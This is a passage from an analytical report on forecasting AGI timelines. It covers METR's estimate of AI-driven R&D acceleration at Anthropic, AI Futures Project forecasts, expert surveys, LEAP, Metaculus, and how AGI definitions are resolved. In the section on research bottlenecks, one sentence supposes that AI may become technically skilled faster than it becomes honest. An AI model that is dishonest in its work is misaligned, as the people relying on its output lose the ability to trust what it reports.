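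Other workers report slower growth. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The gain above 1 doubled in about 7 months over the first year, and by their forecast it would take 20 months to double again. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, these doubling times put AC in early 2029 and late 2033, respectively. Both are probably too long for forecasting AC, because the value of work tends to rise less than coding speed and many respondents don't work at leading AI companies.

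By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12, according to Cotra. If this is comparable with the 4 they reported in April, the gain doubled every 3.7 months over that period. An uplift of 12 would put AC only four months away on Kokotajlo's August inputs, but the staff may have been thinking of more than coding.

### The forecasts from April to August

The full model runs many simulations with different inputs, and it lets AI speed up its own development. Each forecaster chooses weights for the three anchors and then adjusts the result by judgement. In August their forecasts for AC were:

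| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agree on how soon AC could arrive, but the dates by which they give it a 90% chance of arriving are up to 40 years apart. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

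Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three anchors gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same person guessed the inputs for each anchor. However, the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing those inputs.

A median can also move because forecasters change their model, without any news about AI. The AI Futures Project said in December 2025 that improvements to its model since April had shifted its median for full coding automation by three to five years. The changes in the next two updates were smaller. In April 2026, mostly because of faster growth in time horizons, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, both medians moved earlier by about six months.

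### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

The November update was much larger, and its main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The published estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

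- Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gives 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the slopes behind the first figure as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 after it. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was, but it would not be surprised if the speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

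Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which follows directly from METR's numbers. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is attributed to AI. That share is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. If the total speedup were 1.3 or 3, the same calculation would give 1.2 or 2.6.

Cotra's reasoning shows why this effect is much larger than a labour uplift of 1.7. Progress comes partly from training on more computing power and partly from better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithmic progress. If the two contribute equally, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress, because (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.

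In a simple model of algorithms research, where staff and computing power for experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Cotra's range for the doubling has algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. By the same arithmetic, an overall acceleration of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of about 4 to 6. A labour uplift of 1.7 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

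Cotra expects the required uplift to grow, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She guesses that Anthropic would now need an uplift of about 10 to keep progress at double the old pace. Greenblatt's earlier figure for doubling was about 5, and Anthropic's was about 40, so this step is nearly as uncertain as the measurements of uplift.

### A result that the model had nearly ruled out

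In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Such a result could be due to chance, a flaw in the model or a measurement error. If a reader starts from 4%, and thinks METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speedup were real and 10% of the time if it were not, the probability that it is real rises to 25%. If METR would wrongly report such a figure only 1% of the time, the probability rises to 77%.

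Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model, and extrapolated to SAR in several new ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift from each new ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
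| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

To get the earliest date, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Very few simulations met the November condition, so this date depends on a small and unusual part of the model's output. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

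The methods rely heavily on data from one company, so using several of them provides less confirmation than it might seem to. Even so, all of the update's forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. SAR must also qualify as an AC, so Lifland's median for AC is in effect at least two years earlier than it was in August.

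Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is slightly less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can change the date dramatically.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. The missing parts include METR's reasons for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause and for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot check the 80% in the calculation above. If the figure were 40%, the AI-driven acceleration would be 1.4 instead of 1.7.

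A dispute over Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research shows how much a summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

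There are good reasons to trust METR's account. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on deleted material. Its first trial had found that AI slowed developers down, so it was not in the habit of finding large effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and reads the report as implying a stronger case than METR could publish. But the 80% is still a guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain. Seeing the deleted evidence might not settle it, because METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

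### A jump or a steeper line

The same data can also fit a different curve. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph as a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Extending that line gives about 24 points a year instead of 29. If AI caused 80% of the remaining acceleration, its contribution would be 1.5 instead of 1.7.

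The distinction matters because a jump from a new, larger kind of model may not happen again. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a similar jump. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models best predicted held-out data. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

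Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The company's unreleased models rule out that explanation. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit the data, and disputes only how steep the line is after the jump.

The result also depends on which index is used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's version of the index, while on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for automating research. To explain the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores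 may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

### Limits on research other than coding

Something else could still hold up research after AC arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change.

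Some economists expect computing power to be a severe bottleneck. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the recent doubling rules out the strongest versions of this view, since progress sped up without hitting the limit. Computing power could still become a limit a little further on, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case research would slow if computing power stopped growing.

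Davidson therefore updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating after that automation. A forecast for SAR depends mainly on when AI research is automated. A forecast that TED-AI will follow soon afterwards also depends on an intelligence explosion, because SAR would have to produce large further improvements quickly.

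Halstead raised another possible bottleneck in August. AI may become technically skilled faster than it becomes honest or good at judging evidence. If coding work needs all three, uplift could grow more slowly even while benchmark scores keep rising.

### The condition that nobody slows down

Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of its forecasters had assumed this, but the group had not thought much about it. The assumption is important now because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow the improvement of its models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

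If a forecaster thinks SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a slowdown that delays it beyond that year has a 30% chance, their overall probability for 2027 should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

The forecasts could also help cause a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues argue in the same update for an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe. If governments or companies took that advice, SAR might arrive years later than forecast, but the delay would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

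### How AI 2027 has fared

The project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions that its authors could later check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The results for individual measures were mixed:

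- On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The scenario had an AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value by October.
- Uplift in AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start.

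The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected version of the forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the grade to make a new forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

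As more data came in, the estimated pace rose to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven acceleration METR reported was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be ahead on this measure but behind schedule on average because the grade combines past results for many things, including company valuations. Stretching the scenario's dates by an average pace assumes that the pace stays the same, so the resulting dates will be too late if the acceleration is real and continues.

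## Asking people for dates and comparing the answers

Calculating a date from trends requires guesses about growth rates and thresholds. Survey organisers instead give many people a definition and ask them for a date. The answers depend on the definition, on who replies, and on details of the question that should not matter.

### Three rounds of one survey

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Grace's *FAQ* describes several precautions, including paying respondents, keeping the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people worried about AI, and testing the questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered.

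The surveys ask about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). For each milestone, the table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of achieving it.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues ask whether the median moved to 2047 because of real progress or because of an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2023 median, 24 years away, falls within that range. But such a habit would keep the distance constant, and the median went from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

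*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, that appeared in both of the last two rounds. The expected dates for these nearer-term tasks moved only one year earlier on average, which is odd given that researchers brought their HLMI forecast forward by 13 years.

Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but in 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". The figures people quote therefore date from October 2023, before the first reasoning models.

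### Why two similar questions got answers 69 years apart

HLMI requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL requires the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet the median forecast for FAOL was 69 years later.

The team randomly assigned respondents to the questions, so different kinds of respondent cannot explain the gap. The two sets of answers also contradict each other over most of the century. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recalculates the 2023 results and puts the chance of HLMI by 2110 at 80% and the chance of FAOL by then at 50%.

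Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This can explain at most part of the gap. The forecast chance by about 2050 is just over 50% for HLMI and about 20% for FAOL. For the assumption alone to account for this, respondents would have to think there was a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent automation by then.

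The other difference is that respondents in the FAOL group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general. This seems the more likely explanation, and the team could test it by dropping the preliminary questions for a random half of the FAOL group.

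The gap lets writers choose the date that suits their argument. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites 2116 to show that experts are far more conservative than the heads of AI companies. Adamczewski finds that the earlier date, for HLMI, has circulated much more widely.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Half the respondents named the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within three set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Both groups were given the same definition, so the 17-year difference came from the format alone.

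The raw answers show the same effect. Researchers who named years gave a median of 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, while those who gave probabilities gave a median chance of 30% for HLMI within 20 years.

The organisers must then combine the answers. Averaging the dates does not work because some respondents entered enormous numbers, and the average answer for when FAOL would reach a 50% chance was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues instead average the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median probability, but has very low confidence that it is better.

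The choice between mean and median matters most when opinion is split. If six out of ten researchers consider FAOL almost certain by 2100 and four consider it almost impossible, the mean probability is about 60% and the median is nearly 100%. Adamczewski found this kind of split in the actual answers for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The combined date of 2116 is therefore close to few of the researchers' own forecasts.

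Adamczewski also combines the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. This stops people from quoting the answers to only one question. But 2073 isn't an answer to either question, and if the preliminary questions distorted the FAOL answers, they distorted the combined forecast too. Quoting both medians with the wording of each question is safer.

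### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so changes in the results reflect changes of opinion more than changes in membership. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and a sample of the public.

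The panel answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
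- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is a work-share criterion with a base year, a reference population and a cost limit, so it settles most of what OpenAI's charter leaves open. It covers "every" occupation, so a system that falls short in a single profession would not count as AGI. But a system may fail at 10% of tasks, so it could qualify without being able to do any whole job. It could also cost five times as much as a person, in which case employers might have no reason to use it.

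The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047.

A footnote to the same article sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile, describing the milestone as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who combines the footnote's definition with the main text's date will attach 2050 to the wrong milestone.

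### The median without the condition

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the experts give a one-in-five chance that it won't. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 removes this condition.

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
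| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. This is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. The institute could calculate an exact figure from each person's answers.

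The unconditional date is the one to compare with other surveys. The panel's experts put it about ten years later than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median for HLMI was 2047. The definitions would suggest the opposite order, because HLMI covers physical tasks, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people, which makes it harder to reach in almost every respect. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after much progress in AI, which would suggest an earlier date too. The difference must come mostly from who answered and how the organisers asked.

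### Predicting what a panel will say

The question was how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and when, rather than strictly when AGI will exist. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks most of the panel will take five years to accept it should therefore answer 2050.

This caused confusion over an earlier LEAP question. The first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the organisers had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal separates three questions that the report had treated as one: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and what share of the panel will choose it.

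Suppose someone sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time but would also see it wrongly 20% of the time. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

Reporting 36% as this person's belief about AI would be a large overstatement. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. The institute corrected the report but defended the design. It wants to score its forecasters, which requires an observable outcome, and people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal proposes asking both questions. For AGI, panelists would give their own date and then the date when they expect the panel to agree.

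### An early check on the panel

Respondents in the same wave also forecast METR's time horizon, this time for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts'.

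The experts' longer forecast looks slower still. They gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so they expected the horizon to double about every seven months during 2026. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but they allowed at least three years for it, so they expected growth to be about four times slower after 2026. At even one doubling a year from the Mythos result, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028.

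This is a weak reason to suspect that the panel's AGI date is also too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025's progress about equally well, and those with later dates did slightly better. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much work the systems that achieve them will be able to do.

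The panel has come to expect a larger effect from AI. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, members rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In the later wave, experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10, well above the roughly 20% they gave AGI by about the same date, although one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Many of them seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

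### Metaculus and its four tests

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has attracted about 1,900 forecasters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people trade on predictions, reproduces the criteria. A single system must be able to do four things:

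- pass as human in a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, when connected to suitable robot hardware;
- score at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam-style questions;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.

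The Metaculus question defines AGI by ability, without reference to work or cost. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a month-long project, so a Metaculus date may be too early as a forecast of AI that can do most cognitive work. The date may also be too late, because a system that could do every office job would still fail if it could not build the car.

The criteria have not changed, so the question is useful for following opinion over time.

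| When | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Mid to late 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | Not shown |

The first row comes from Metaculus itself, and the second from a page for a related question by Anthony (2020). The median date moved later by three years during 2025 and then returned to where it started. New participants may explain some of this movement, since the question had about 1,500 forecasters in early 2025.

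Manifold's traders, using the same rules, arrived at 2036, but that figure is an average, while Metaculus reports a median. A few very late possibilities can make an average years later. If someone gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2046, the median is 2030 and the average is 2036. The two sites' forecasts may therefore be much closer than their headline figures. Only 23 people had traded in the Manifold market.

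Forecasts on related questions are not always consistent. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for a "weakly general" system, which faces easier tests, and 28 months for the wait from there to superintelligence. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date then shown for the first general AI system. Medians don't add up exactly, and the sum probably understates the wait. A timeline built from several Metaculus medians also combines the views of different groups, since 357 people forecast the wait for superintelligence and about 1,800 forecast the weaker system.

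### From capability to economic effects

Two people who agree on a date for AGI may expect very different things to follow from it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separate these beliefs. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for 2030:

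- **Slow.** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61% chance. Yet the median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

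In the rapid scenario, which is close to many definitions of AGI, economists expect the economy to grow by 3.5% a year, which is not explosive growth. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts as a whole attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

Karger and colleagues also find that most of the disagreement among experts about the long-run economy comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than how soon such AI will exist. To see the difference, suppose everyone expects 2.4% growth without rapid AI progress. If two forecasters both expect 4% growth with rapid progress, but one gives such progress a 20% chance and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.7% and 3.0%. If both instead give it a 30% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other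 8%, their forecasts are 2.6% and 4.1%. The experts' actual answers look more like the second case.

The three scenarios resemble those in LEAP's early question, which gave respondents only three options. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that even the "slow" option assumed a lot of progress, which could pull answers towards earlier dates. This objection has become less convincing for software, since by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of METR's 12-hour tasks, although test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. The objection is stronger for robots, because the slow scenario also has them unloading dishwashers in some homes.

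Forecasts of adoption are much lower than forecasts of capability. LEAP's experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The 2025 forecast may have been too low, since the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share of hours spent using generative AI at 5.7% in August of that year, though the panel's question allows the organisers to choose another study.

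Metaculus forecasts show a similar contrast. The site's forecasters expect a general AI system in 2030, but its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* shows American employment only 0.5% lower in that year and 4% lower in 2035. In a separate Metaculus question, the median forecast is that about 40% of Americans will have jobs five years after AGI, a fall of around a third. Part of the difference arises because AGI may well come later than 2030, which would make 2035 too soon to see the full effect. Only 28 people answered the question about jobs after AGI, so their view may not be typical of the site.

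### The forecasts side by side

The table combines dates from surveys, platforms and individuals, including some that earlier sections derived from trends or removal tests. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI" among participants in its previous survey. The name could mislead, because the survey defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work and cost.

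| Forecaster | Date made | Criterion | Feasible or adopted | Conditions | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Feasible | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI researchers, FAOL | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Feasible | None stated | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project survey | For 2025 | Better than people at every cognitive task | Feasible | None stated | 2030 |
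| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professional, 90% of non-physical tasks, up to 5 times the cost | Feasible and on sale | Arrives before 2100; panel majority agrees | 2050 (about 2057 without the first condition) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Four tests, including a model car | Feasible | None | April 2030 |
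| Alexander | 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Feasible | None stated | 2034 |
| Khoja | 2025 | 95% on the Hendrycks score | Feasible and released | None stated | End of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI preferred to the world's best human researchers (SAR) | Feasible | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Planned Obsolescence (Cotra) | January 2026 | AI that could sustain and copy itself without people | Adopted | None stated | Before 2036 |

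The order of the dates doesn't follow the difficulty of the criteria. Cotra's criterion is among the most demanding in the table, since it requires working mines, factories and robots, yet her date is earlier than that of LEAP's experts, whose criterion requires only very good office work. FAOL and HLMI describe nearly the same event, but their medians are 69 years apart.

Comparing medians also exaggerates disagreement, because most of these forecasts cover a wide range of dates. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2045. LEAP's experts give their version of AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Their medians are more than 20 years apart, but both consider arrival in either the 2030s or the 2050s quite possible.

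A broad forecast calls for different plans than a single date does. If a labour ministry took Alexander's 2034 as a deadline and needed five years to set up a retraining programme, it would start in 2029, when by Alexander's numbers there would already be more than a 25% chance that AGI had arrived. If the ministry instead spent its whole budget preparing for an early date, there would be a one-in-four chance that AGI would not arrive until after 2045. A sensible plan would include some measures that work within two years and others that are still useful after twenty.

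### What pooling hides

The FutureSearch chart of 15 forecasts puts Metaculus on the same scale as forecasts of when AI could do most cognitive labour better and more cheaply than people. But the Metaculus question requires a robot to assemble a model car, which isn't cognitive labour, and sets no limit on cost. If robotics is the last of the four tests that AI passes, the chart will make Metaculus forecasters look doubtful about cognitive work when their doubts are about robotics.

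The chart also puts crowd forecasts beside individual ones. The range around one person's median reflects that person's uncertainty, but a crowd's range may also include disagreement among its members, so it can suggest more uncertainty than any one of them has. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, for example, the median chance of full automation by 2048 was 20%, but a quarter of the researchers gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

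Most forecasters on the chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus crowd, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. In early 2026, the dates moved earlier again. Because the forecasters use different criteria, these shared shifts probably reflect news about AI rather than changes in wording. But the forecasters read one another's work, so the shifts are not 15 independent pieces of evidence.

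FutureSearch concludes from this pattern that forecasters who can predict which way they will revise a forecast should revise it now. If someone gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance but thinks next year's figure is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, today's figure should already be 50%.

### Disagreement about words and about the future

To find out why two dates differ, it helps to look for cases in which only one thing changed.

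| What stayed the same | What changed | Difference in the median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Every task" or "every occupation", with the questions around them | 69 years |
| AI researchers, 2023, and the definition of HLMI | Asking for years or for probabilities | 17 years |
| Alexander's beliefs about AI | AI that *could do* 90% of knowledge-work jobs, or *does* half of them | About 10 years |
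| 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023 | Kokotajlo or Erdil | 36 years |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra or Lee | About 40 years |
| LEAP's definition of AGI | Experts or superforecasters | 3 years |
| Metaculus' four tests | February or October 2025 | 3 years |

The largest difference comes from wording, but it is hard to call it a disagreement about definitions because the two definitions describe almost the same event. The 17-year difference is unrelated to definitions. Both differences are measurement errors, and they show that many respondents had no settled date in mind before the question suggested one. A survey median for a distant event could easily shift by a decade or two if the organisers had asked differently.

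Forecasters who have thought hard about one definition are less likely to be swayed by a question's format, and their largest disagreements are about what will happen. Pairs such as Kokotajlo and Erdil, or Cotra and Lee, disagree more than forecasters typically do, because people arrange debates between those with opposing views. As groups, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave dates only three years apart.

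Epoch AI's comparison of forecasters highlights Lifland and Erdil, who have very different dates for AGI. Their crucial disagreement is about what follows from better benchmark scores, so a correct prediction of next year's scores would not show which of them is right. It would be more useful to ask them how much AI will have sped up research, or how many complete jobs employers will have handed over to it, when the scores reach a stated level.

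## Deciding whether a definition has been met

When a forecast of AGI comes due, someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. There are five common ways to make this decision, which forecasters call the resolution.

| Method | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 95% on the Hendrycks score | The result depends on the test conditions, or AI passes without the ability that matters |
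| Official statistic | The Census Bureau's share of firms using AI | The agency changes the question, or measures adoption when the forecast was about feasibility |
| Panel vote | A majority of LEAP's panelists | Members vote according to their own definitions |
| Company declaration | A developer announces AGI | The company gains from the verdict |
| Contract procedure | Microsoft and OpenAI's agreements | The parties rewrite the contract before anyone uses the procedure |

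Agencies design official surveys for their own purposes rather than to settle forecasts. A forecaster who had bet that the Census Bureau would find at least 15% of firms using AI would have won mostly because the Bureau broadened its question. A rule can prevent this by naming the exact survey question and stating what happens if the agency changes it.

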